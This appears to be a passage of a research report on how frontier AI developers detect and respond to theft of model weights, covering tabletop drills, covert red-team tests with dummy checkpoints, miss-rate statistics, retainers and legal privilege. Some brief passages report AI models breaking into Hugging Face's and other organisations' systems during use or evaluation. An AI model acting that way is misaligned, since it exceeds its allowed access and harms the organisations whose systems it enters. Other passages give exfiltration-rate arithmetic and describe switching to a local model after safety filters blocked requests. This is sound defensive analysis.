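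The organisers reported a modest, believable benefit. Clayton Romans, who helped lead the programme at CISA, told Axios that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at each company, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. In a real theft, this could save hours in getting outside help, but the developer would still have to decide by itself whether to disconnect the server.

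Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Lucas, an AI security practitioner and early supporter of the programme, disagreed in *Thoughts*, a set of reflections on the exercise, and leaned towards expecting existing security procedures to adapt. For weight theft, Lucas is mostly right. Stealing a checkpoint is data theft, and responders already know how to revoke accounts and trace transfers. Their decisions change, however, because the training run was expensive and stolen copies of the weights cannot be taken back.

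Lucas also considered "information sharing" too broad a goal. AI companies are one another's competitors, customers and suppliers, and each may see more risk than benefit in revealing a breach. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among their priorities, so the problem remained in 2026. An exercise can at least make the goal specific. In the Friday scenario, the lawyer has to say on Saturday morning whether the company would tell a rival that uses the same cloud provider about the incident.

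Since then, there has been some public planning for incidents. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier developers, published a brief that separates the voluntary exchange of safety information from formal incident reports to a government authority, and it covered the same topic in slides for a NIST workshop that month. The distinction would be useful at 9 a.m. on the Saturday, when the players may confuse an informal call to an agency with a legally required report. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on the AI industry's preparations for worst cases. Preparing for public anger would give executives and communications staff far more practice than it would give the people who cut off a transfer.

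### Do exercises make the response faster?

Grance and colleagues call tabletop exercises cost-effective for checking plans, but they offer this as professional guidance and give no measurements. The accounts of CISA's first exercise are even weaker evidence of improvement. They come from organisers and participants, mostly within days of the event, and several of the companies quoted sell AI security products. These accounts support the claim that people found the exercise useful and met the right contacts, but not that anyone would now stop a theft sooner.

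To show that tabletop exercises speed up incident response, a researcher would need response times from before and after the exercises, and a comparison group. Comparing companies that hold exercises with companies that don't would mislead, because those that do probably also have bigger security teams and better tools. Following one company over time has a similar weakness if it hires staff or buys software in the meantime. The most convincing design would randomly assign some teams to take part in tabletops and then give every team the same unannounced drill. Real thefts are too rare, and frontier developers too few, for actual incidents to show whether the exercises work.

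The case for tabletop exercises is stronger when they are claimed to do something narrow, such as expose unclear authority. A company doesn't need statistics to see this problem. If an exercise shows that two executives both believe they can stop a run, or that neither does, the company has found a fault that would have delayed its response. Finding the fault doesn't repair it, so the follow-up list matters as much as the discussion.

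The main objection to tabletop exercises is that most start with the alert, so they don't test detection. In the Friday-night scenario, the facilitator announced at 10 p.m. that a monitoring system had noticed the transfer, and nobody had to show that the system would notice it. Lucas argues that security teams make their biggest gains in detection. A company could become very good at discussing its response while its monitoring would miss a real transfer. It might then first learn of the theft from outsiders, as happened in many of Mandiant's cases.

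Planners can meet part of this objection by leaving the alert out of the scenario. The exercise could open with a call from the FBI, which has found what looks like the company's model on a foreign server. The players then have to work out whether the weights are genuine, when they left the company's systems and which logs still exist. They can also ask why no alert fired and assign an engineer to find out, but the engineer can't answer that during the exercise. Someone has to send data out of the protected system and check whether the monitoring raises an alert.

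## How is detection tested with simulated attacks?

In a simulated attack, authorised testers do some of what an intruder would do on live systems. This tests whether the organisation's monitoring detects them, which a tabletop exercise doesn't, and shows how staff react. Such tests are called "red teaming", but AI companies also use the term for attempts to make a model produce harmful output, which don't show whether the company would notice a theft.

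### Surprise attacks, joint exercises and replays

In security, a red team works towards an agreed goal, such as reaching a certain server, without warning the defenders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the EU's rules for such tests at banks, explains that staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the result. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test.

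In a joint exercise, often called purple teaming, the testers carry out one attack action, the defenders look for traces of it, and the two sides compare results. If no alert fired, they can often find the cause and fix it the same day.

Automated replay uses software to run known attack techniques from a script. Some of these techniques come from published red-team reports. For example, Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory AA24-326A* (2024) explains how companies can emulate techniques that CISA's testers used against a US infrastructure organisation. A replay uses few enough resources to run every night, so it can catch a software update that has disabled an alert without anyone noticing.

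The methods differ in which questions they can answer.

| Question | Unannounced red team | Joint exercise | Automated replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an alert fire? | Yes, for the routes the testers chose | Yes, and often why not | Yes, for every technique in the script |
| Did a person read it? | Yes | No, because staff are waiting for it | Only if the alert enters the ordinary queue unmarked |
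| How long did the decision take? | Yes | No | Rarely, because staff learn to recognise the replay |
| Could investigators reconstruct the attack? | Yes, if they work without the testers' notes | Partly: both sides can check which actions left a record | Partly: the software can check the same thing |

A test of a US federal agency shows why it helps to keep these questions apart. In 2023 CISA attacked the agency's network for five months without telling its security operations centre, the team that handles alerts. By the end of that period, the centre did not appear to be investigating the intrusion. CISA then spent three months working with the defenders.

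The agency had problems that more detection software would not have fixed. Some of its tools quarantined several of the testers' programs, but staff didn't always check those alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators noticed something odd and investigated it for weeks without the security centre knowing. The agency also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the fifth month it had lost the records from the first two or three months.

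A bug in one of the testers' programs sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. If the afternoon lasted five hours, the traffic averaged about 3.6 megabits per second, a rate that would move a one-terabyte checkpoint in 26 days.

### A test with a dummy checkpoint

To simulate weight theft, testers should try to copy a checkpoint out of the company's systems. They should not use real weights, since a mistake could turn the test into a theft. They can instead use a dummy checkpoint, a file of meaningless numbers with the size, format and type of name of a real one. The dummy sits on the same kind of server as a real checkpoint, under the same access rules and monitoring. If the monitoring recognises weights by a label, the dummy needs that label too. The copy goes to a machine belonging to the company or its testers.

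A control team of perhaps four people, including a lawyer and a contact at the cloud provider, knows about the test. The team agrees on the transfer rate, the account the testers will use and the conditions for stopping. If the responders are about to call the FBI, the control team has to step in, but it should note the time first, because the response was genuine until then.

Placing the dummy on a spare server will make the company look faster than it is, because disconnecting a machine that nobody needs is an easy decision. At least some tests should use a server that is used for a small real job the company is prepared to lose.

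| Step | What to record | Where to look if it is slow or fails |
|---|---|---|
| The copy starts | Time, file size, rate and account used | |
| An alert fires | Time, severity, and whether the developer or the provider received it | Alert rules |
| A person opens the alert | Time, the person's role, and how many alerts were ahead of it | Staffing and false alarms |
| Someone judges what it is | Time, the decision and the reasons given | Training, and records of legitimate transfers |
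| Someone orders a stop | Time, who gave the order and whom they had to ask | Authority in the response plan |
| The transfer stops | Time, and the share of the file already copied | Technical controls and the provider's contract |
| An investigator reconstructs the event | Start time, account, volume and destination, compared with the testers' log | Log retention and access |

The investigator in the last row must not have seen the testers' plan. Otherwise the company will learn only that its logs are consistent with an attack the investigator already knew about.

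Suppose the testers copy a one-terabyte dummy file at 100 megabits per second, which takes 22 hours. An alert fires after 30 minutes, but it has a low severity rating and nobody opens it for five hours. The analyst needs 40 minutes to judge it, the order to cut the connection takes another 20, and the provider carries it out 30 minutes later. By then the transfer has run for seven hours and copied about 32% of the file. Because the alert sat unopened for five of those hours, the company would gain little from a more sensitive alert rule, and might even lose time if the rule added false alarms to the queue.

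The company also has to decide in advance what counts as a success. If an analyst opens the alert the day after the copy finishes, the company has detected the theft, but only after the whole file has left. A test meets the timing condition only if a person or an automated system stops the transfer before an agreed share of the file has left.

At least one version of the test should start with the ordinary permissions of an employee who works with weights. An outside intruder has to do several suspicious things to reach the server, and each gives the defenders a chance to notice. An engineer already has access, so the monitoring has to detect an authorised person doing something unauthorised. That is harder, and an exercise that starts from the internet may never test this. The testers can work with a volunteer from the research team or use a test account with the same permissions.

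The test also has to cover the cloud provider. The federal agency's defenders did not monitor part of their outbound traffic because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it. A developer and its provider could easily make the same assumption about each other. The record should therefore include whether the provider's own monitoring raised an alert, when the provider told the developer, and whether either company could have stopped the transfer alone. According to CISA, organisations rarely test attack paths that run from one organisation into another, partly because of legal agreements and network ownership. A developer will probably need to negotiate permission for the test in its cloud contract.

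Smaller files need tests of their own. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that attackers could make a copy 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss, reducing a transfer of months to days. The main experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, so the ratio for a frontier model may differ. For a one-terabyte checkpoint, the reported range would mean:

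| Outbound rate | Full copy | 16 times smaller (62.5 gigabytes) | 100 times smaller (10 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |

The testers can repeat the test with dummy files of 62.5 and 10 gigabytes, without compressing anything. In the seven-hour example, the company would have stopped the full copy after a third of it had left, but would have lost either of the smaller files completely. At 1 gigabit per second, the smallest file transfers in 80 seconds. No on-call analyst can read an alert and act on it that quickly, so this file tests whether the company has an automatic block. A company without one has to rely on a limit on the outbound rate.

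### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a company runs *n* tests and stops the transfer every time. If its defences miss a fraction *p* of attempts, and the tests are independent, the chance of that perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, all successful | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
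|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A company that misses 45% of thefts would still detect five out of five about one time in 20, so a perfect score on five tests can't rule out a miss rate that high. Bringing the upper bound on the miss rate below 5% takes 59 tests without a miss. If the company misses one of the 59, the bound rises to about 8%, and the company needs 93 tests in total, with no further misses, to bring it below 5% again.

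Even these figures are too favorable to the company, because real tests aren't independent. Sixty replays of one script in one night all depend on the same few alert rules, so they may provide little more evidence than a single run. Staff also stay watchful for a while after a test, which makes the next success more likely. When the company repairs a fault, its earlier results come from a system that has since changed.

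The tests are also not a typical sample of thefts. Staff at the federal agency were used to catching the techniques of their own internal red teams. When CISA used different techniques, it got past nearly all of the agency's detections. A high score against familiar testers can therefore mean mainly that the defenders have learned the testers' habits. Testers also work under deadlines and legal limits that may not constrain a foreign intelligence service.

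The larger problem is that a miss rate is an average over the attacks that the testers chose, whereas a thief looks for the weakest route. If a developer has ten routes out of its network and stops every transfer on nine of them but none on the tenth, testers who picked routes at random would report that it stops about 90% of transfers. A patient thief who found the tenth route would succeed every time. Reporting results separately for each route, starting point and file size is more informative, but it leaves only a few tests in each group, so the bounds on each miss rate become very wide.

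Some biases make detection look weaker than it is. Testers often get help that a thief would not have, such as a working account inside the network, because paying them to spend months getting in would waste most of the budget. The test then measures only the later stages of the defence and leaves out the chance of catching the thief during the break-in.

### CISA's published tests

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two red-team tests that it had run at the same time, with similar methods, on a government organisation and a water utility. The utility's staff isolated three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated attacks* (Starks, 2026). The government organisation never responded, which the testers confirmed by reading its security staff's email, where the alerts had arrived.

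The details resemble the failures in the 2023 test more than they suggest a shortage of equipment. Paganini (2026) recounts in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the government organisation's analysts faced thousands of false alarms, many with higher severity ratings than the real alerts. They eventually examined some of the real alerts but couldn't find out who owned the system involved or what it was for, so they marked the activity as a false positive. They had no written escalation procedure and tended to wait when unsure.

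WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. Comparing two organisations in different sectors can't prove this, since they differed in many other ways. The explanation is still believable, because CISA saw analysts at the government organisation hesitate over these same points.

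The utility passed only the first stage of the test, although Starks's headline describes it as passing. After its defenders shut the testers out, colleagues who knew about the test gave the testers access to a machine so that the exercise could continue. From there the testers gained full control of the network domain and reached sensitive business systems and every employee's email. The utility's monitoring flagged some of their activity in the cloud, but only after they had got in. The defenders also isolated a machine that the testers had reached on the way to the utility's control systems. The second half of the test is more relevant to the theft of model weights, because an insider at an AI developer would start with roughly the access that the testers were given.

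The 20-minute figure also needs some care. In 20 minutes, an attacker could take 150 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which is 15% of a one-terabyte file or all of a copy one-sixteenth the size. A developer's staff would probably also hesitate longer before stopping a training run than before isolating an employee's workstation, because stopping a run can waste hundreds of thousands of dollars, while isolating a workstation inconveniences one person.

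CISA's other published tests had similar outcomes. CISA (2023) reported that its team gained lasting access to a large infrastructure organisation with mature defences and moved between several of its sites. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes the test that Security Boulevard later used as material for replay. The testers took over that organisation's domain and sensitive business systems. Counting the federal agency and the August 2026 pair, the testers got deep into all five organisations. Five is too few to estimate a rate, and CISA rarely publishes such reports, presumably doing so when it thinks others can learn from them. The reports are therefore much better evidence of how detection fails than of how often it fails.

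### The tests that banks must take

EU law requires the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. An outside provider first spends about four weeks studying who is likely to attack the firm and how, and the testers base their attacks on that research. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide to the law, gives three years as the maximum interval between tests.

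The European Commission's rules require at least three scenarios and at least 12 weeks of covert attacks on live systems. Where relevant, the defenders include staff of the bank's outside technology suppliers, who also don't know about the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can still test the later stages.

When the attack phase ends, the testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders have ten weeks to write their own, and the two sides must replay the attack step by step in that time. They then hold a joint exercise, partly to cover what the covert phase couldn't test. The bank must also produce a plan that names who will fix each fault. A frontier developer could adopt most of this unchanged, with a dummy checkpoint as the attackers' target.

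Even so, the EU's schedule yields very little statistical evidence about any one bank. If a bank ran three scenarios every three years and detected them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 63% after the first round, and the bank would need 59 years to reach 59 scenarios. The regime is useful because each test finds specific faults that someone then has to repair.

The UK has a similar programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial institutions. It reports weaknesses in detection, including poorly tuned monitoring and trouble detecting data leaving their systems. Compromised suppliers and malicious insiders were among the most common scenarios, which supports including both in a test that simulates the theft of model weights.

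The review counts 469 successful tactics across the 13 tests, an average of 36 per test. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so these figures don't show how often the testers succeeded. Its findings on detection and response also don't include a detection rate.

In the review, the institutions graded their own handling of threat intelligence and rated themselves above their targets in every area. Many gave themselves their highest ratings for day-to-day operations, which the Bank of England took as a sign of well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats. Testers then found gaps in detection on the live systems. The self-assessments and the tests didn't measure quite the same thing, but the difference in results is a reason to give a developer's self-assessment much less weight than a test. The gaps have also persisted, as the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* had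 already listed detection and response among the areas that firms needed to work on.

### What AI developers have disclosed

In *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025), OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments. OpenAI said the work helped it find vulnerabilities, improve detection and strengthen its response. It did not publish the number of tests, a detection rate or any response times, or say whether the testers had tried to reach model weights.

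The tester, SpecterOps (2026), has confirmed that it worked with OpenAI's red team and defenders, in an announcement that OpenAI had selected it for early access to cyber-capable models. Both companies gain from advertising the connection, but there is little reason to doubt that the tests took place. The tests also covered production systems, which is a good sign because a test confined to office computers would be much less relevant to the security of model weights.

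Two other OpenAI disclosures describe security work but don't show whether the company would detect theft. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people examined over 100 service areas, with independent retesting of the fixes they deployed. This is evidence of effort to fix vulnerabilities, but not of the ability to notice an intruder who exploits a remaining one. OpenAI has also described how experts at CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, looked for security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. They tested whether someone could attack the product, not how the company handles its security alerts. OpenAI announced further testing after its July 2026 incident.

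In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic said it expected periodic, independent testing by expert red-teamers to be part of its security standard. The company's May 2025 announcement on security controls does not include a detection rate or a response time.

Developers have a good reason to keep such figures private, because a list of missed attacks would help the next attacker. But they could publish results after fixing the faults, and CISA and the Bank of England have both published results without naming the organisations tested. Anonymity would be harder to preserve for frontier developers, because there are so few that readers could often guess which company a result described. A developer could still disclose how many dummy-checkpoint tests it ran in the past year, how many transfers it stopped in time, and how long its slowest response took, without revealing which routes had failed.

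## What does a retained response firm add?

A retainer is a contract signed in advance under which an outside firm agrees to help respond to a breach. Frontier developers have their own security staff, so a retainer mainly adds forensic investigators, who have usually seen many more intrusions than any single company has.

### What the contract buys

Terms vary, but a retainer usually includes a guaranteed response time, a block of prepaid hours, use of the firm's forensic tools and an agreed rate for further work. Many firms let customers spend unused hours on a tabletop exercise or a simulated attack, and some include a yearly exercise.

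The guaranteed response time may run until someone returns the call, an investigator starts work remotely, or one arrives on site. In the Saturday example, the analyst rules out a legitimate transfer one hour after the copying begins. If the analyst then calls a firm that promises to start remote work within four hours, its staff may not start until five hours after the copying began. At 1 gigabit per second, a one-terabyte copy would have finished almost three hours earlier. At 100 megabits per second, about 23% of the file would have been copied by then. A retained firm can therefore help stop a slow theft, but the developer's own staff must be able to cut the connection without the firm to stop a fast one.

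The firm contributes more to the investigation, which can take longer than the prepaid hours allow. A block of 200 hours covers five investigators for one week. Mercor (2026), which supplies frontier developers with work by human experts, announced in late June that it had completed its investigation of a March breach.

A firm hired early can also learn the company's systems, help test them and install sensors before an incident. According to *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, this preparation makes the later response faster and more precise.

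### What to settle before the breach

The contract doesn't by itself give the firm's investigators any access. The developer has to create accounts for them, keep those accounts disabled until needed, and decide who can enable the accounts at night. RAND's third security level requires screening for everyone with access to the weights, and a developer can't complete that screening for a team of outside investigators during a theft.

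Investigators can do most of their work from logs, without accessing the weights. But they often copy a compromised server's disk as evidence, and if that server stores model checkpoints, the copy includes the weights. The developer should agree with the firm in advance that such copies stay on the developer's premises. It also has to consider who owns the firm. Google owns Mandiant, for example, so a rival developer might hesitate to show Mandiant its research code.

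If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider may hold the logs and may accept requests only from named customer contacts, so the cloud contract should let the response firm request logs directly. The firm also needs people who understand GPU clusters, the large groups of AI chips used for training. Taking one server offline to preserve evidence can stop a job that runs across thousands of chips. An investigator who has never seen a checkpoint move between data centres will also struggle to recognise an abnormal transfer.

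The investigators' software needs checking too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the AI-hosting company tried to analyse an attack with commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It advises vetting such a model and having it ready before an incident, partly to keep stolen credentials from leaving the company. A frontier developer could use one of its own models, unless that model is suspected of carrying out the attack.

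### Why a lawyer often hires the firm

In the United States, a company usually calls outside lawyers, who then retain the response firm, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Defending the Privilege of a Forensic Report* describes. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the response firm CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020, according to a CrowdStrike report cited in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023).

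The main reason is to keep the findings out of court. People who sue over a breach can demand relevant documents through a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege can shield communications between a lawyer and consultants who help the lawyer give legal advice. Work-product protection can shield material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protection makes the underlying facts secret, so a company can still publish the time of an alert or a disconnection.

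To decide whether a response firm's report is privileged, courts often ask whether the firm would have written much the same report without a lawsuit, and an existing retainer can suggest that it would. Capital One, a US bank, suffered a breach in 2019. Its lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton signed an agreement with Mandiant that July, but in May 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report (Heuer, 2020, *Data Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged*). Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* attributes the dispute largely to the bank's existing retainer with Mandiant.

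The earlier work that helps a firm respond quickly can also weaken the claim that its report is privileged. To protect privilege, Debevoise & Plimpton recommend signing separate agreements for routine and breach work, paying from the legal budget and limiting who receives the report. A developer can draft the breach agreement in advance, so that it needs only signatures when a breach happens.

A developer can also run two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for its engineers. A court accepted this arrangement after the breach of the retailer Target. In a later case against the law firm Clark Hill, the court rejected a similar claim because it saw no evidence that the second response firm had done any work on the incident. After a weight theft, a second team that did real work would give more outsiders access to the developer's most sensitive systems.

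The law on privilege is still changing. In a bribery case involving the utility FirstEnergy, a US appeals court protected an investigation from disclosure because lawyers had led it in response to the company's legal exposure, even though the findings later informed business decisions. National Law Review's *Court Decision Provides Guidance on Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) applies the ruling to breaches, but the ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. An Australian court considered reports on a breach at the insurer Medibank, upholding privilege for CrowdStrike's but denying it for Deloitte's, according to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025). Medibank appealed over the Deloitte reports.

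### How lawyers and insurers change an investigation

In *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues studied how this arrangement affects the technical work. They interviewed 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 technical responders, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. The first 29 interviews examined the role of cyber insurance, and the remaining 40, which included 23 lawyers, focused on what lawyers advise and why. They also collected 24 insurers' lists of approved response firms in 2020 and did so again in 2022. Finally, they presented 12 general claims at an online workshop with 61 viewers. They dropped the claim that companies often replace a response firm midway, because participants contradicted it.

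An insured company that detects a breach calls its insurer's hotline. A law firm typically answers and recommends a response firm from the insurer's list. Listed firms agree their prices in advance, typically at a discount of about 30%. A company that prefers another firm must have it added when buying the policy, and may have to pay the difference in price. CrowdStrike appeared on 13 insurers' lists in 2022 and Mandiant on ten, so a developer with a retainer at either firm could still find that its insurer won't cover the full bill.

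One workshop participant pointed out that the lists also have a benefit, because firms with agreed contracts and rates don't have to negotiate during a crisis. A retainer has the same benefit. Woods and colleagues concluded that insurers' coordination helps most when a company has few resources and no response plan, which is unlikely to be true of a frontier developer.

Every lawyer interviewed took part in contracting with the forensic firm. If the firm was already monitoring the client, most lawyers ended that contract and drafted a new one for the breach, while a minority wanted a different firm. All but one kept control through regular meetings, often daily. Most accepted that passing communications through a lawyer made the work less efficient, but they usually let investigators speak directly to the client's staff for tasks such as obtaining logs.

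The effect on written records was larger. Most participants discouraged formal reports or written advice on repairs. One responder estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, and another recalled a long argument over whether a report could describe a server as vulnerable. After a theft of model weights, the record could matter a year later if the FBI found a copy of the model abroad and a new team had to learn which systems the first investigators had checked.

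The study is good evidence of what US lawyers advise, but much weaker evidence that this advice does harm. The researchers didn't measure how long investigations took, and suggested that others test its effect on the time to contain an incident. They also warned that participants had an interest in not blaming their own profession. The interviews predate the FirstEnergy ruling, which may have made some lawyers less wary of written reports.

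### Does privilege make people franker?

Supporters of privilege argue that investigators write more honestly when they don't expect an opponent to read their words in court. A commentary published on JD Supra extends this argument to exercises and audits, which a company may avoid if the resulting list of weaknesses could later help someone sue it.

Some of the evidence in *Lessons Lost* supports this argument. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now produced none. This is one person's recollection, though other lawyers also blamed recent rulings. If weaker protection did reduce the number of reports, strengthening it might bring some back.

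But a frank report helps only if it reaches the people who can fix the problem. A responder told Woods and colleagues that IT directors can use forensic reports to get funding for security, but not when the report goes only to lawyers. Most of the lawyers in the study thought companies were as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed. The minority seem more likely to be right about a long list of faults across a GPU cluster, because engineers need written items they can assign and check.

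Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident-response material whether or not a lawyer directs the work, while requiring breached companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. This would keep much of the frankness without letting companies hide what happened. Until the law changes, a developer can at least have its engineers keep a factual timeline and a list of repairs outside the lawyers' investigation, though a court may see them.

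### Which AI companies have used outside firms

Public statements identify several cases from 2026:

- OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps ran a malicious version of Axios, a software library, on March 31. In OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), dated April 10, the company mentioned engaging a forensics and response firm but didn't name it.
- OpenAI again engaged an unnamed firm after malware reached two employees' devices, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated May 13.
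- After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. OpenAI (2026) put the start of their work in "the early days" of its response, which followed an alert on July 19.
- Hugging Face was working with outside forensic specialists by July 16, five days after the models first read files on its servers. It didn't name them.
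- Mercor used Mandiant and Latacora, a security firm. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) dates the intruder's access to March 24–30, and Fortune (2026) reported on April 2 that an outside investigation was under way.

These dates show only the latest each firm could have started work. In their announcements, the companies don't mention a retainer or say how long after the first call the firm began, so a firm might have started within an hour or after several days of negotiation.

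OpenAI said CrowdStrike's role in July was to validate OpenAI's findings and help identify improvements, while OpenAI's own responders carried out the first containment. Outside validation makes a company's account more credible, but it is not evidence that the outside firm sped up the response. OpenAI mentioned only its own responders when describing two earlier alerts, on June 27 and July 5, even though the second led them to discover an administrator-level compromise. A retainer is useful only if staff can recognise which alerts justify calling the firm.

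Anthropic did not name a forensic firm when it disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes work with Irregular, the partner whose test environment was involved, and talks with the evaluator METR about a review. Anthropic found the incidents by reading records of its own tests and reported no intrusion into its own network, so the disclosure is little evidence of whether it has a response firm on retainer.

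### What an assessor should ask

A signed retainer is a document, the second-weakest grade of evidence for readiness. An assessor can learn more by asking:

- When does the guaranteed response time start, and what must the firm have done by the end of it?
- Which events require a call, and may the analyst on duty make it without approval?
- Which investigators have passed screening, and which of them have worked on a GPU cluster?
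- Will the cloud provider release logs to them directly?
- Does the guarantee still hold when many customers call at once? The LiteLLM attack that reached Mercor affected many companies, and a response firm has a limited number of investigators.
- Who will write down the findings, and will the engineers be allowed to read them?

The answers remain untested until someone calls the firm in a drill. Suppose an analyst calls at 2 a.m. on a Saturday about a dummy checkpoint, under a contract that promises remote work within four hours. An investigator phones back after 25 minutes, ready to start. But the only engineer who can enable the firm's accounts is away until 9 a.m. on Monday, so the investigator sees no logs for 55 hours. The firm was ready on time, and reading the contract would not have revealed the delay. The developer can then authorize a second person to enable the accounts and repeat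 the drill on another weekend to check that the change works.

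## What do developers' public documents show?

Most large Western developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these policies and found weight-security measures in eleven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but not in that of Naver, a South Korean company. But a policy can cover weight security only with rules on who may open the files, and leave out how staff would notice or stop a theft. It also matters whether a company is promising something or describing what it already does, because a promise is not evidence of how the company would respond to an incident today.

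### What Anthropic says it already does

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The security chapter of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mostly describes existing practice.

Anthropic lists several detection measures: central logs of security events, analysed by software; automatic alerts for suspicious activity; continuous network monitoring; decoys for intruders; and monitoring of access to the model weights. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Fewer people therefore have legitimate access at any one time, so the monitoring team has less to watch.

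The limits on outgoing data have also helped detection. To set them, staff had to work out how data normally leaves the company's systems, and knowing this would help an analyst recognize a legitimate transfer sooner. Anthropic adds that its systems "can block" unusual traffic when they detect it. This could mean that the block is automatic or that an analyst has to trigger it. A company needs an automatic block against a heavily compressed copy on a fast connection.

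Anthropic wrote much less about response. The report's section on rapid response covers jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), against which the company aims to strengthen its defences within days to weeks. The security chapter gives no target time for responding to a theft of weights and doesn't identify who may cut a connection. Outside partners that run Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and penetration tests, but the published list doesn't mention helping to stop a theft.

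The company's earlier plans were more specific. Its policy's change log still includes a non-binding list from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026), when it planned playbooks for investigating alerts, a system for analysts to manage incidents, and decoys that included fake model weights. In the 2025 report, Anthropic confirmed the central logs and the decoys, but didn't mention the playbooks or whether any decoy looks like a checkpoint. The report only summarizes many measures, so Anthropic may well have built the playbooks and a checkpoint decoy, but an assessor would have to ask.

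Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. That is just above the 5% RAND asks for at its third level, though RAND counts only the security team.

### Whom the protections are meant to stop

The ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" and states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic counts anyone as a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The bribed engineer from RAND's list of attacks would therefore fall outside the standard.

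Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion in the same month it announced the new protections. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluates developers' safety practices, presumes that Anthropic did this because it couldn't meet the old standard, which is a guess. The project also objects that the exclusion probably covers many employees, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access. The second person's approval reduces this danger, because one stolen account shouldn't be enough.

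### What Anthropic has promised since

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the current version took effect on 8 July. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to that level unilaterally, so it hasn't promised to stop most state attackers.

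In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The eight governance measures in the current version don't include this commitment or any exercise. Anthropic may have finished the procedures and seen no need to keep promising them, but either way, outsiders can no longer hold the company to the promise.

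Anthropic's newer plans concern detection more than response. In the October 2026 edition of its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set a target of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027. AI would search these records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The policy describes such targets as public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. The January target implies that the records were still incomplete in October 2026.

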